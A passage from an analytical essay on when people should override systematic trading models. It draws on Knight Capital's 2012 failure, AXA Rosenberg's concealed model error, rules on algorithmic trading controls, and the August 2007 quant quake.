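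In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, the system that sends orders to exchanges. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began repeatedly sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Their monitoring screen did not display limits, and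 it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and incoming orders then set off Power Peg there too. The orders stopped after about 45 minutes. Knight had made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second.

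By then Knight owned about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and was short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. Holding both long and short positions gave it some protection against a move in the whole market, but it had never wanted any of these $6.65 billion of positions, and stopping the router did not close them. Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the positions' value. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and noted that this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

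Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. A second technician could have found the missed server, and anyone who followed up the emails would have had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened. After the open, a control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault at once. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but the router never received that information. Knight already had a loss-triggered automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

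Nobody had told Knight's technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. Suppose a ten-minute pause would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business, while ten more minutes of a real fault would have cost $100 million. Pausing would then be worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above 1%. The decision should be easier still for a slow trend-following fund, because it has no customers' orders to fill and a ten-minute delay costs very little when it means to hold positions for weeks.

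### AXA Rosenberg, 2007 to 2010

A fault in a fund manager's model may do damage so slowly that nobody uses the kill switch. AXA Rosenberg invested for institutions using a model that picked shares largely without human interaction. One part of the model estimated which companies were attractive, another estimated risk, and an optimizer balanced the two to recommend a portfolio. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the firm introduced a new risk model in April 2007, and two programmers made a mistake in the code that connected it to the optimizer.

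Some of the risk figures reached the optimizer as percentages and others as decimals, and the code failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 5% sent as 0.05 would be read as 0.05%. The optimizer therefore gave far too little weight to risks that shares have in common, such as those affecting a whole industry. Clients complained about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, and the SEC attributed both partly to the error.

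Nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and simulations before the launch did not reveal the mistake. Daily reconciliation probably would not have revealed it either, because the portfolios could match the optimizer's recommendations exactly while the recommendations were wrong. An employee found the error in June 2009, when he compared a newer risk model with the existing one and got unexpected results.

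He argued for fixing it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, who had developed the model, wanted to wait until the newer risk model was ready. Rosenberg told the employees who knew about the error to keep quiet and said not to tell the chief investment officer, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). News of the error then spread slowly.

| Who | When they learned of the error |
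|---|---|
| Rosenberg and a small group of researchers | June 2009 |
| A London team investigating the model after clients' complaints | Early September 2009 |
| The chief executive | Late November 2009 |
| The SEC | March 31, 2010 |
| Clients | April 15, 2010 |

In July 2009 the firm was still blaming volatile markets for its results. Its investment committee approved the correction on September 24, but some members did not know that the change corrected an error. When a director asked about the model's performance in early October, Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The firm fixed its US portfolios in September and the rest by early November.

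The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. Clients recovered all of it, and the SEC (2012) imposed another $27.5 million in penalties. The SEC described the cases as its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million of the penalties, and the SEC barred him from the industry. He and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

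AXA Rosenberg had a written rule that should have led staff to report the error in its model in June 2009. The SEC noted that staff had to tell the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel about any breakdown in risk controls that had cost $25,000 or might cost $100,000. But the chairman, who controlled 21% of the company and led the only group with full access to the code, told them not to report the error. One senior executive argued for telling the chief executive. The London team got further because it was running its own tests of the model and reported to the chief investment officer. By August it was close to finding the error, and in early September the researchers admitted it. A reporting rule works much better when people outside the control of the model's author can run their own tests.

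Rosenberg's choice to leave the error in place also complicates the idea of an override. If "the model" means the code as written, correcting it was a human intervention. If it means what the designers intended, clients had been holding the wrong portfolios since 2007, and after June 2009 they held them because a person had decided not to fix the error. The second reading seems to me to fit better with what clients thought they were paying for. Man AHL warns in general terms that it may leave faults unfixed and undisclosed. That differs from assuring clients that a broken control works, as AXA Rosenberg's staff did, but it could leave an investor equally unaware of a fault.

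### What the rules require, and of whom

The US market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers and dealers that can send their own or their customers' orders to an exchange. As the SEC described the rule in the Knight case, these firms need controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. A fund that trades through a broker is a customer under this rule. The fund's adviser has a separate duty to act in clients' best interests and disclose material facts, and the SEC relied on that duty in the AXA Rosenberg case.

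The European Commission's standard gives more operational detail. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. The UK kept the standard when it left the EU and maintains its own version. ESMA's February 2026 briefing left the standard unchanged; the ESMA (2026) announcement describes the briefing as a non-binding complement to the existing requirements.

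Investment funds and their managers generally do not need an investment firm license under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. Responsibility for the controls therefore depends on how they reach the exchange.

| How the orders reach the exchange | Who is responsible for the trading controls |
|---|---|
| EU: an unlicensed fund uses a broker's electronic connection | The broker |
| EU: a licensed investment firm uses a broker's electronic connection | Both |
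| EU: a fund is itself a member of the exchange | The fund |
| US: a fund trades through a broker | The broker |

In the EU, the broker must run controls separate from the client's and check beforehand that the client meets the requirements. ESMA also expects clients that trade by algorithm to have their own controls. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program sets the price, timing or quantity, even if a person approves every order, so the rules still apply.

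A broker's controls protect a fund from only some mistakes. They should stop an order for $2.5 billion of copper that was meant to be $25 million, but they will not stop a $25 million purchase that should have been a sale, because the broker sees the order and not the forecast behind it. AXA Rosenberg's error could have produced normal-looking orders for more than two years. Investors depend mainly on the manager's own checks to catch faults inside the model.

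A 2024 review by European regulators, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, found that most investment firms used pre-trade controls, though their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA responded with some expectations that would have helped at Knight. It expects firms to compare a customer's original order with the total of the smaller orders it is split into, so that they can catch a program stuck in a loop. ESMA also does not consider an IT department to have the powers to challenge a trader independently, and Knight had left its response mainly to its technology team.

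Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. But at some firms, nobody was clearly responsible for the controls, policies were out of date, or compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge anyone. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA required two of the ten to provide attestations, or formal assurances, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

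The FCA started with the firms' own compliance assessments, then requested data and met the firms. The extra steps matter because a firm's assessment of itself can be badly wrong. Knight's staff reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule, and its chief executive signed the yearly certificate less than five months before the failure. The SEC found that the reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

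## Overriding for news the model cannot see

The best case for discretion in a systematic fund is when a person knows a decisive fact that is missing from the model's data. A trading system can then work as designed and still hold a position that a well-informed person would refuse. Suppose a program buys a company's bonds because the company's latest accounts look healthy, and that morning the company's only factory burns down. The accounts no longer describe the business accurately, as anyone who has read about the fire would know.

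### The broken leg

The classic example of the argument comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula might give a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick to 90%, however well the formula works for professors in general.

Meehl mostly defended formulas against some colleagues' distrust. His book quotes another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who called it a fallacy to reason that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then this delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. The percentage does leave out a great deal about the individual, but someone who studies the individual won't necessarily predict better. If the extra details have no reliable link to reoffending, or the person weighs them badly,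 80% is still the better estimate.

A broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from a formula, because a doctor can confirm it and its effect on walking is almost certain. Meehl warned that people see such exceptions too often, and later studies comparing human and statistical judgment have mostly supported him. People may treat a professor's tired look, or a complaint about films last week, as another broken leg. In a fund, the factory fire is a similarly good reason to override the model, but a chief executive's nervous tone on a conference call probably isn't.

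### What a blocked trade costs

A fund is about to buy a position that should earn 0.2% if the forecast still holds and lose 5% if the news has voided it. If p is the chance that the news has voided it, the expected result of buying, in percent, is

0.2 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 0.2 − 5.2p

The expected gain from buying is zero when p is 0.2/5.2, or about 3.8% (roughly one in 26), so blocking the trade pays only if the chance is higher than that. If the true chance is 1%, buying earns an average of 0.2 − 0.052 = 0.148%, so each block costs the fund about 0.15% of the position on average. If it is 10%, each block saves an average of 0.32%.

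The one-in-26 standard is harder to meet than it looks, because real broken legs are rare and a person who looks for them will also block sound trades. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 trades, five of which news has voided, and catches four of them. The table shows how the result depends on the number of sound trades the reviewer blocks by mistake, with gains and losses in percent of one position's value.

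| Share of sound trades blocked | Number blocked by mistake | Profit forgone | Losses avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 4% | 20% | +16% |
| 10% | 100 | 20% | 20% | About zero |
| 20% | 199 | 40% | 20% | −20% |

A reviewer who catches 80% of the disasters but blocks one sound trade in ten adds nothing, because a hundred missed gains of 0.2% cancel out four avoided losses of 5%. The reviewer may still have a good reputation in the firm, since colleagues remember only the avoided losses.

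If the price has dropped by four of the five percentage points before anyone can act, only about 1% is left to save, and the break-even chance rises to 0.2/1.2, or 17%. If the fund already owns the position and selling it costs 0.1%, the break-even chance is 0.3/5.2, or 5.8%. It is far lower when the news might leave the fund with an asset it can never sell, because the possible loss is then the whole position. In that case, a chance of 0.2/100.2, about one in 500, is enough to justify a block. Halving the position instead of blocking it doesn't change these figures, because it halves both the cost and the benefit.

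### Decisions with a known outcome

Renaissance's withdrawal of its margin from a failing firm in 2008 is one of the few cases with a clear result. Renaissance was already worried about the firms it traded through. Brown told Goldman Sachs that his colleagues spent a lot of time with those firms and examined the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. A program could have used those prices, but Simons acted on the two executives' request for a meeting, which no database contained.

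As a rough illustration, suppose Renaissance had put the chance of the firm's failure at 0.5%, and that half of failing firms ask for such a meeting but only a tenth of sound ones do. Out of 10,000 firms, 25 failing ones and 995 sound ones would ask, so the request raises the chance of failure to 25/1,020, or about 2.5%. If moving the margin costs 0.2% of it and a failure would cost 20%, moving it is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 1%. On these numbers, Simons was right to leave, and would have been right even if the firm had survived, which was still about 97.5% likely.

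Brown told the story 15 years later, was unsure of the month and did not name the firm, so outsiders can't check it. People also tend to retell stories about overrides that proved right. If Simons had pulled money out of other firms that turned out to be sound, Brown would have had little reason to mention them.

An earlier success is harder to interpret. In 1987 James Ax, who developed trading models for Simons, overrode the model and bought Eurodollar futures, a bet on short-term dollar interest rates. The trade helped the fund avoid that year's stock market crash and earn a double-digit return, according to Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman*, a reader's notes on a 2019 book about Renaissance. The notes do not identify any fact that Ax knew and the model lacked, so the trade could have been good judgment or luck.

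A year after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most managers who had held on to Russian-listed assets still could not sell them, according to Reynard (2023) in *Investors with Russian fund exposure remain in limbo*. Russell Investments' *Russia/Ukraine* recounts that prices in Moscow weakened through mid-February and dropped sharply after President Biden said on February 18 that he was convinced Russia had decided to invade. On February 24, the day of the invasion, shares on the exchange fell by a record 30% (Cohn, 2022). Prices rose the next day after the first sanctions turned out no worse than investors expected, and some managers bought. Russia's central bank closed the exchange on February 28 (Funds Europe, 2022).

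The managers who bought on February 25 had read the same news as those who sold. If they expected either a 30% rebound or a total loss, buying had a positive expected return as long as the chance of a total loss was below 30/130, or 23%. A manager who considered how far prices might fall but not whether the exchange would open on Monday could easily have underestimated that chance.

Man Group was among the sellers. Its chief financial officer, Antoine Forterre, told Reuters (2022) on March 1 that the firm's exposure to Russia and Ukraine was "negligible". It had first cut its holdings in December, in a discretionary emerging-markets fund, and its other strategies had begun reducing risk in the previous two weeks. Forterre did not mention AHL, and it is unclear whether people or programs made the later cuts. AHL's trend signals and volatility scaling could have taken it out of Russia without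 an override. The December cut is better evidence of human foresight, but the discretionary fund had no model to override.

Betting against Russian shares did not solve the problem, because a short seller has to buy the shares back to collect the profit. *Ukraine conflict reminds quants that operations matter*, a commentary written weeks after the invasion, warns that a future test on past prices could show a large gain from shorting these shares in 2022, when most investors could not trade them. As older examples of the same weakness, it cites Malaysia, which effectively froze offshore holdings of its currency in 1998, and the futures broker Refco, whose collapse in 2005 left clients rushing to move their business elsewhere. Joris Tolenaar of the quant firm Transtrend recalled that trends were strong in 2008 but the banks were in trouble.

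These cases are closer to Meehl's broken-leg example than most political news. The person overriding the model only has to recognize that the fund may be unable to trade at the forecast price or collect what it is owed, which doesn't require forecasting prices better than the model.

### The Brexit vote

Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, on June 23, 2016, was a different kind of exception. Everyone knew the date in advance, and nobody knew the result. Polls were close, but bookmakers and most investors expected a vote to remain. Some funds reduced their exposure in the weeks before, with quants the exception, according to Taub (2016), in *How Ready Were Hedge Funds for the Brexit Rout?*

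Many trend followers held gold and the yen, which had been rising for months, and had bet against riskier currencies such as the Mexican peso. Those positions made money when Leave won. Trend-following programs gained 0.71% on June 24, while the average hedge fund lost 0.18%, according to Reuters' *Computer-Driven Hedge Funds Beat Human Managers on Brexit Night* (2016). AQR's $13.3 billion computer-run strategy made 5.2%. Winton, another systematic firm, made 3.1%, and its positions were evidently not determined by the politics of its founder, David Harding, who had given £3.5 million to the Remain campaign.

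Man AHL's results that day varied by program. Financial Advisor (2016) reported gains of 1.3% for Diversified and 0.9% for Alpha, and losses of 0.5% for Evolution and 0.7% for Dimension. It also put the average hedge fund's loss at 1.1%, using a different index from the one that may have produced the 0.18% figure, so the size of the models' lead is uncertain too.

Anthony Lawler of the investment firm GAM told Reuters that people had cut risk, computers had followed the trend, and "machines won". GAM had recently bought a systematic manager, so Lawler had an interest in that conclusion. Most of the people he compared with computers were reducing their own discretionary portfolios rather than overriding models. Some managers did shrink their models' positions before the vote, but Reuters did not name them or give their results.

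Those managers probably gave up some profit, but that doesn't make the decision a mistake. If Leave had a 25% chance and market prices were fair, a fund that gained 5.2% on the Leave vote would have lost about 1.7% on a Remain vote, since 0.25 × 5.2 ≈ 0.75 × 1.7. Halving the book would have halved both the gain and the loss and left the expected return at zero. On average, sitting out forgoes only the model's ordinary profit for one day, which is about 0.04% for a fund expecting 10% a year, or 0.02% for half the book. Trading costs could well be larger. A brief cut before a scheduled vote is therefore cheap insurance at best and a small waste at worst, and the result of one vote can't show which.

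### Decisions without a known outcome

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Simons wanted to override the trading system and buy gold. Elwyn Berlekamp, who was running Medallion, refused. Novel Investor lists the jump in gold and oil prices before Simons's request, which suggests he would have missed at least some of the rise. Medallion returned 56% after fees that year, and Fin24 linked the improvement to a switch to shorter-term trading. The fund did well without the gold, but the trade might have added to its return. Judging that would require knowing when Simons would have bought and sold, and how much.

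His request would also fail the rule Brown described in 2023, because it would have added a position rather than reduced risk. Gregory Zuckerman, whose book is the source of the story, interviewed Simons for more than ten hours and spoke to over 40 current and former employees. He told the podcast host Barry Ritholtz that Renaissance's founders had to fight an instinct to trade on the news and sometimes gave in. Near the end of 2018, with share prices falling steeply, Simons called the manager of his personal fortune and asked whether to buy protection. Zuckerman's stories suggest that even people with long experience of models still see news that seems to justify overriding them.

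The results of D. E. Shaw's two known overrides are equally uncertain. The Financial Times described the firm's cut to its Russian shareholdings as quick but gave no date. Moscow's share index began to fall sharply in late February 2014, on reports of extra soldiers in Crimea, and at one point lost more than 10% in a day. It later recovered from its March lows but was still down 11.7% for the year when Investment Week published *Time to Putin some cash?* If D. E. Shaw acted on the first reports of soldiers, it probably avoided a large loss. If it waited until Russia formally annexed Crimea on March 18, it sold after much of the fall and may have missed part of the recovery.

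There is no public record of the date, size or price of the cut in Volkswagen bets after the 2015 emissions scandal. The reasoning is easier to defend than the result, because such news can strengthen a forecast that it ought to cancel. A program that buys shares when they look cheap might compare a carmaker's price of €160 with reported earnings of €16 a share, a ratio of 10. If news of cheating sends the price to €110, the ratio drops to about 7 because the reported earnings do not yet include fines and recalls, and the program would buy more. A trend follower would sell after the same fall and might need no override.

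The start of the pandemic in 2020 created the same problem on a much larger scale, since airlines' accounts from before the virus reflected full planes. Jeffrey Rosenberg, who managed systematic bond funds at BlackRock, reduced the weight of signals based on such data, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Quants Get Schooled After Liquidity Storm Upends Trading* (2020). This was a good use of discretion by Meehl's standard, because Rosenberg only had to notice that the accounts were out of date, not predict the course of the virus.

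Other managers changed different things. Bloomberg's *After Quant Bust 2020 Comes a Reckoning for Stock Math Wizzes* (2020) covered an HSBC fund and the Dutch pension manager APG. The article on bond funds also described the Dutch firm Robeco.

| Firm | What changed | Result reported that spring |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | Less weight on company accounts in a credit strategy | A multi-strategy fund narrowly ahead of its benchmark |
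| HSBC | Risk target down 30% by early March | Fund up 2% for the year |
| Robeco | People postponed or timed some trades | Credit fund ahead of its benchmark |
| APG | Portfolio managers could override models | A faster response, with no figures |

None of these results isolates the effect of the human decision. Robeco's manager attributed his fund's lead to its defensive holdings. HSBC acted on worsening short-term indicators, and it is unclear whether the resulting 30% cut came from a rule or a committee. The evidence from APG is the opinion of its head of quantitative strategies. There is no public record of a comparable override by Man AHL in those weeks, and Renaissance's losses over 2020 raise the separate question of whether a model has stopped working.

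A shadow portfolio would have helped, but only with realistic assumptions about trading. JPMorgan estimated that a typical systematic credit portfolio lost 12% in the first quarter of 2020, slightly less than the market's 13%. The portfolio's loss was 14% without the bonds that investors probably could not have traded, Bloomberg reported. A firm that compared its overrides with the 12% figure would be judging them against trades it probably could not have made.

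### Turning an exception into a rule

When an exception recurs, a fund can write it into the model. Someone first has to define the exception precisely enough for a program to recognize it, for example as a national vote within the next five days or a security on a sanctions list. Researchers then collect past cases, including the ones where nothing bad happened, and decide how much to cut positions and for how long. Because the response is set in advance, staff don't have to argue about it when the event arrives and people are frightened.

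When markets became illiquid and trading costs rose in 2020, BlackRock's bond model automatically required a much stronger signal before trading, so turnover fell sharply without anyone blocking individual trades. Robeco left part of this decision to people, who chose whether to trade or wait.

Some quant firms also turned the pandemic into a data input. Goldman Sachs Asset Management's quant team built a coronavirus risk factor in January 2020 to measure its share portfolios' exposure, according to One News Page's *Goldman Sachs quant investors overseeing $75 billion built a new pandemic-era risk*. *Quant firm deploys new metric for Covid sensitivity* reports that Los Angeles Capital, a $20 billion firm, later added a measure of shares' sensitivity to Covid-19. Man FRM, Man Group's fund-investing business, blamed quant equity funds' repeated losses that year on a new "Covid factor" missing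 from academic models, Hedgeweek (2020) reported.

Such a measure can be simple. Researchers might compare each share's returns with an index of virus news and find that an airline loses 2% when the index worsens by one point, while a supermarket gains 0.5%. A fund with $10 million in each would then lose $200,000 on the airline and gain $50,000 on the supermarket, a net loss of $150,000. Cutting the airline position to $2.5 million would bring the net loss to zero. The program can make this adjustment every day across thousands of shares, which a person could not do. But people had to decide in January 2020 that the virus was worth measuring, when there was almost no history for estimating these sensitivities.

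In the early 2000s, Renaissance was collecting news stories, company reports, insiders' trades and insurance claims, according to Novel Investor. A fact that only a well-read employee could have known in 1990 might have been in the model's data ten years later. If so, employees had one less reason to override the model, although having the data doesn't guarantee a useful forecast.

Rare events are much harder to turn into rules, because there are too few of them to test the rules on. If a fund has traded through ten referendums without a 5% loss, the true chance of such a loss could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten referendums in a row would pass without one about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). To be similarly confident that the chance is below the 3.8% in the earlier calculation, the fund would need about 77 referendums without one. A rule based on three or four events is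 mostly someone's judgment written as code, but it can still be worth having because it applies the same judgment every time and has an expiry date.

Funds will probably never be able to write rules for some warnings. A fund could decide in advance to move its margin whenever the cost of insuring against a broker's default passes a certain level. Renaissance was already studying those prices in 2008, but a rule based on them would not have covered two executives asking for a meeting.

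## Cutting risk during a sudden loss: August 2007

A sudden loss puts people under pressure to override a model even when no news gives them a reason to. They can see only that the fund is losing money much faster than its risk estimates allow for, and they may have just a few hours to decide whether to cut its positions.

The best-documented case is the second week of August 2007, which traders call the quant quake. Some of the most consistently profitable quant funds lost between 5% and 30% in the first part of that month. Prices recovered much of the loss on Friday, August 10, and managers who had cut their positions on Wednesday or Thursday missed part of the recovery. Most of the hardest-hit funds were market-neutral, owning some shares and shorting a similar value of others, so moves in the whole market should have had little effect on them. The main share indexes rose slightly on Tuesday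 and Wednesday while these funds lost heavily.

### How one fund's selling forces others to sell

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, the MIT researchers Khandani and Lo (2007) proposed what is now the standard explanation, that at least one large firm closed a market-neutral share portfolio in a hurry, probably because of losses elsewhere. American home buyers were defaulting on their mortgages, and securities backed by those loans were falling in value and hard to sell. A firm that needed cash could sell shares much more easily.

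Suppose the firm owns share A and is short share B. To close the portfolio, it sells A and buys back B, which pushes A's price down and B's price up. Every other fund that owns A and is short B now loses on both positions, although nothing has changed at either company.

Leverage then turns a small price move into a large sale. Suppose a second fund has capital of 100 and positions of 600. If its positions lose 2%, it loses 12 and has 88 left. To get back to six times its capital, it has to shrink its positions to 528, so a 2% loss leads it to close 12% of its book. Its trades push A down and B up again, and a third fund has to cut its positions too. Some funds cut because their lenders insist, and others because of their own loss limits or because somebody is frightened, but the effect on prices is the same whatever the reason.

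In *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*, Kane and Enos (2008) described the August 2007 losses in their own market-neutral portfolio. Its daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.228% from January 2005 to August 7, 2007. It then lost 4% on August 8 and another 4% on August 9, each a loss of more than 17 standard deviations. They argued that only widespread selling could explain losses in every country and sector at once. A 10% cut is a modest and sensible response to a volatile market, but if every quant fund makes one, they all suffer badly.

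Spreading money across different quant strategies gave little protection. Kane and Enos compared their portfolio with a rough simulation of a much faster strategy, which bet that three-day price moves would reverse. The correlation between the two was 18% from January to July and 84% in the first half of August.

Funds had similar positions partly because researchers who study the same past prices and accounts tend to find the same patterns. Many also used the same commercial software to measure risk. But the losses did not depend on the quality of the patterns. In a thought experiment by Khandani and Lo, many funds own the shares with odd identification numbers and short the ones with even numbers. If a large fund closes that portfolio quickly, all the others lose money, even though the strategy never had any logic. A manager can therefore learn very little from a sudden loss of this kind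 about whether the model's forecasts still work.

The selling stops when someone is willing to take the other side. Kane and Enos thought some quants recognized the bottom on Friday, but that managers who pick shares by studying companies played a larger part in stopping the selling. Those managers had watched shares jump and plunge without news for two days. Because the press had linked the moves to quant funds, the managers saw no need to act immediately, and they stepped in once prices became too attractive to ignore.

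### Simulating the quake

Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy and used its results to measure how unusual that week was. Each day the strategy buys US shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, in proportion to the gap. If the average share rose 1% yesterday, a share that fell 1% gets a long position and one that rose 5% gets a short position twice as large. The strategy makes money when price moves partly reverse the next day and loses money when they continue, as they do while a large seller is liquidating a portfolio.

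The simulation covered about 3,600 stocks in 2007 and ignored trading costs, so nobody could have earned its returns in practice. Its leverage of 8 to 1 is also an estimate of what managers would have wanted, made without data on any fund's actual borrowing. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006, so a manager who wanted to keep earning the 1998 return would have needed positions nearly four times as large. Khandani and Lo calculate leverage by adding the long and short positions together and dividing by capital, so $100 long and $100 short on $100 of capital counts as 2 to 1. They treat that as unleveraged, and positions four times as large give 8 to 1.

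The table gives their returns. The last column shows the capital of a fund that starts with 100 on Monday evening and keeps the total value of its positions unchanged all week.

| Date in August 2007 | Unleveraged return | Return at 8 to 1 | Capital at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | 95.4 |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | 84.0 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | 72.6 |
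| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | 96.3 |

The fund loses more than a quarter of its capital in three days and regains nearly all of it on the fourth day. Khandani and Lo calculate a leveraged loss of only 1.72% for the whole week, which includes a gain on Monday, by adding the daily returns without compounding them.

Adding up the returns means assuming that the fund never reduces its positions. By Thursday evening it would have had positions of 800 on capital of 72.6, or leverage of 11 to 1, which its lenders might not have allowed. A fund that reset its leverage to 8 to 1 every evening would have ended Friday with 92.6, so resetting alone roughly doubles the four-day loss, from 3.7% to 7.4%. A fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening would have ended with 84.4, and one that closed them would have stayed at 72.6. Halving them on Wednesday evening instead would have reduced the loss,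 leaving about 90.

The evidence for forced selling is the pattern of these returns. The wider market was calm on Tuesday and Wednesday. The losses were largest in shares of medium-sized companies, which suit this kind of trading best because the largest companies offer too little profit and the smallest are too hard to trade. Prices also recovered, which they probably would not have done if investors had learned something lasting about the companies.

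The pattern can't show who sold first or why. A lender may have demanded cash, but Khandani and Lo also considered that several quant managers may have each decided it was prudent to borrow less, without realizing that others were doing the same. If so, the selling began with managers using their discretion to reduce risk.

A second paper with the same main title, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), used trade-by-trade prices and five portfolios built on well-known patterns, including one that bought shares that were cheap relative to the company's accounting value. It dated the first signs of selling to July and the start of the sustained wave to the market open on Monday, August 6. It also found signs that traders who normally profit by absorbing other people's orders pulled back from August 8, which left prices even more sensitive. At 8-to-1 leverage,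 the portfolio of cheap shares would have lost 24% between the morning of August 1 and the close on August 7. A manager who cut positions then could not have recovered the full loss on Friday, even though prices returned to where they had started the week.

In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some professionals knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even the people directly involved had understood the wider situation. Both papers call their conclusions tentative, and Lo had a stake in the reputation of quant investing through his firm, AlphaSimplex. I still find the forced-selling explanation convincing, mainly because of the rebound, but it was much harder to see on Thursday evening than it is now.

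### Cutting or holding

A market-neutral fund might have capital of 100 and positions of 600, half long and half short. Its lenders require capital of at least 10% of positions. A 5% loss on the positions costs 30 and leaves capital of 70. The positions are still worth about 600, because the long side has shrunk and the short side has grown. Capital is now 11.7% of positions, so a further loss of 1.7% would bring the fund to its lenders' limit. The fund has to decide whether to cut its positions before that happens.

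Suppose the fund keeps its positions of 600 and they lose another 3%. The loss of 18 leaves it with capital of 52, which supports positions of only 520, so its lenders force it to cut to that level. Prices then rebound by 8%, and the fund earns 41.6 and ends with 93.6. If it had halved its positions to 300 after the first loss, it would have lost 9 in the second decline and earned 24 in the rebound, ending with 85.

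If the second loss is 9%, a fund that holds its positions loses 54 and has 16 left. Its lenders then force it to cut its positions to 160, so the same 8% rebound earns only 12.8 and the fund ends with 28.8. A fund that had already halved its positions loses 27, earns 24 in the rebound and ends with 67. The table also includes a smaller cut and ignores trading costs.

| Positions after the first loss | Final capital if the second loss is 3% | Final capital if the second loss is 9% |
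|---|---|---|
| 600 (hold) | 93.6 | 28.8 |
| 450 (cut by a quarter) | 92.5 | 53.1 |
| 300 (cut by half) | 85 | 67 |

Halving gives up 8.6 in the milder case and saves 38.2 in the worse one, so it beats holding on average if the chance of the worse case is above about 18%. Cutting by a quarter gives up only 1.1 and saves 24.3, so it beats holding if that chance is above about 4%, and it beats halving until the chance reaches about 35%. It gives up so little in the milder case because the fund that holds ends up selling anyway, just before prices recover.

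If the fund also holds 50 in cash as a reserve, it starts with 150 and has 120 after the first loss. If it holds its positions through a second loss of 3%, it has 102, is not forced to sell, and recovers to 150 in the rebound, compared with 135 if it had halved. After a second loss of 9% it has 66, which is still above the required 60, so it keeps all its positions and ends with 114, compared with 117 if it had halved. With the reserve, holding therefore gains 15 over halving in the milder case and loses 3 in the worse one, so halving is better on average only if the chance of the worse case is above 83%.

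Both versions have the same forecasts and price moves, but the reserve changes the answer because it removes the forced sale at the bottom that makes holding so dangerous. A promise of future credit is a poor substitute, since lenders tend to withdraw credit when collateral loses value.

Holding reserves lowers returns in ordinary years. If positions of 600 earn 18 a year, the return is 18% on capital of 100 and 12% on capital of 150, before any interest on the cash. Kane and Enos advised managers to ensure they had enough capital for times of stress, but Khandani and Lo explained why competition discourages this. Even if all managers agreed to borrow less, each could attract investors by quietly borrowing more while the others kept to the agreement.

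The example also treats the second loss as fixed, but in a quake its size depends partly on what other funds do. A single small fund can halve its book without affecting prices, but if twenty similar funds halve theirs on the same evening, a 3% loss could easily become a 9% one. Each manager has a good reason to cut early, and together they cause the loss they feared. After August 2007, Kane and Enos expected quant managers to be even more eager to get out first next time.

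### What Renaissance did

Three accounts describe how Renaissance Technologies handled the quake, and they disagree about whether it sold.

The earliest account is the 2016 Fin24 profile, reprinted from Bloomberg. Unnamed insiders told its reporters that Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of the fund, within days. Executives feared that further chaos would wipe out the fund. They prepared to reduce risk and were about to sell when the market rebounded. Medallion gained 85.9% in 2007, and the article's lesson is "Don't mess with the models."

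Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book, as quoted in Jewish Insider's *Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager Jim Simons*, describes Simons as scared and unsure whether the firm could survive losing much more. He decided to go ahead and sell more of the firm's share positions until the market stabilized. After the funds returned to profit, some people complained that the gains would have been larger if he had not overridden the trading system. He replied that he would make the same decision again.

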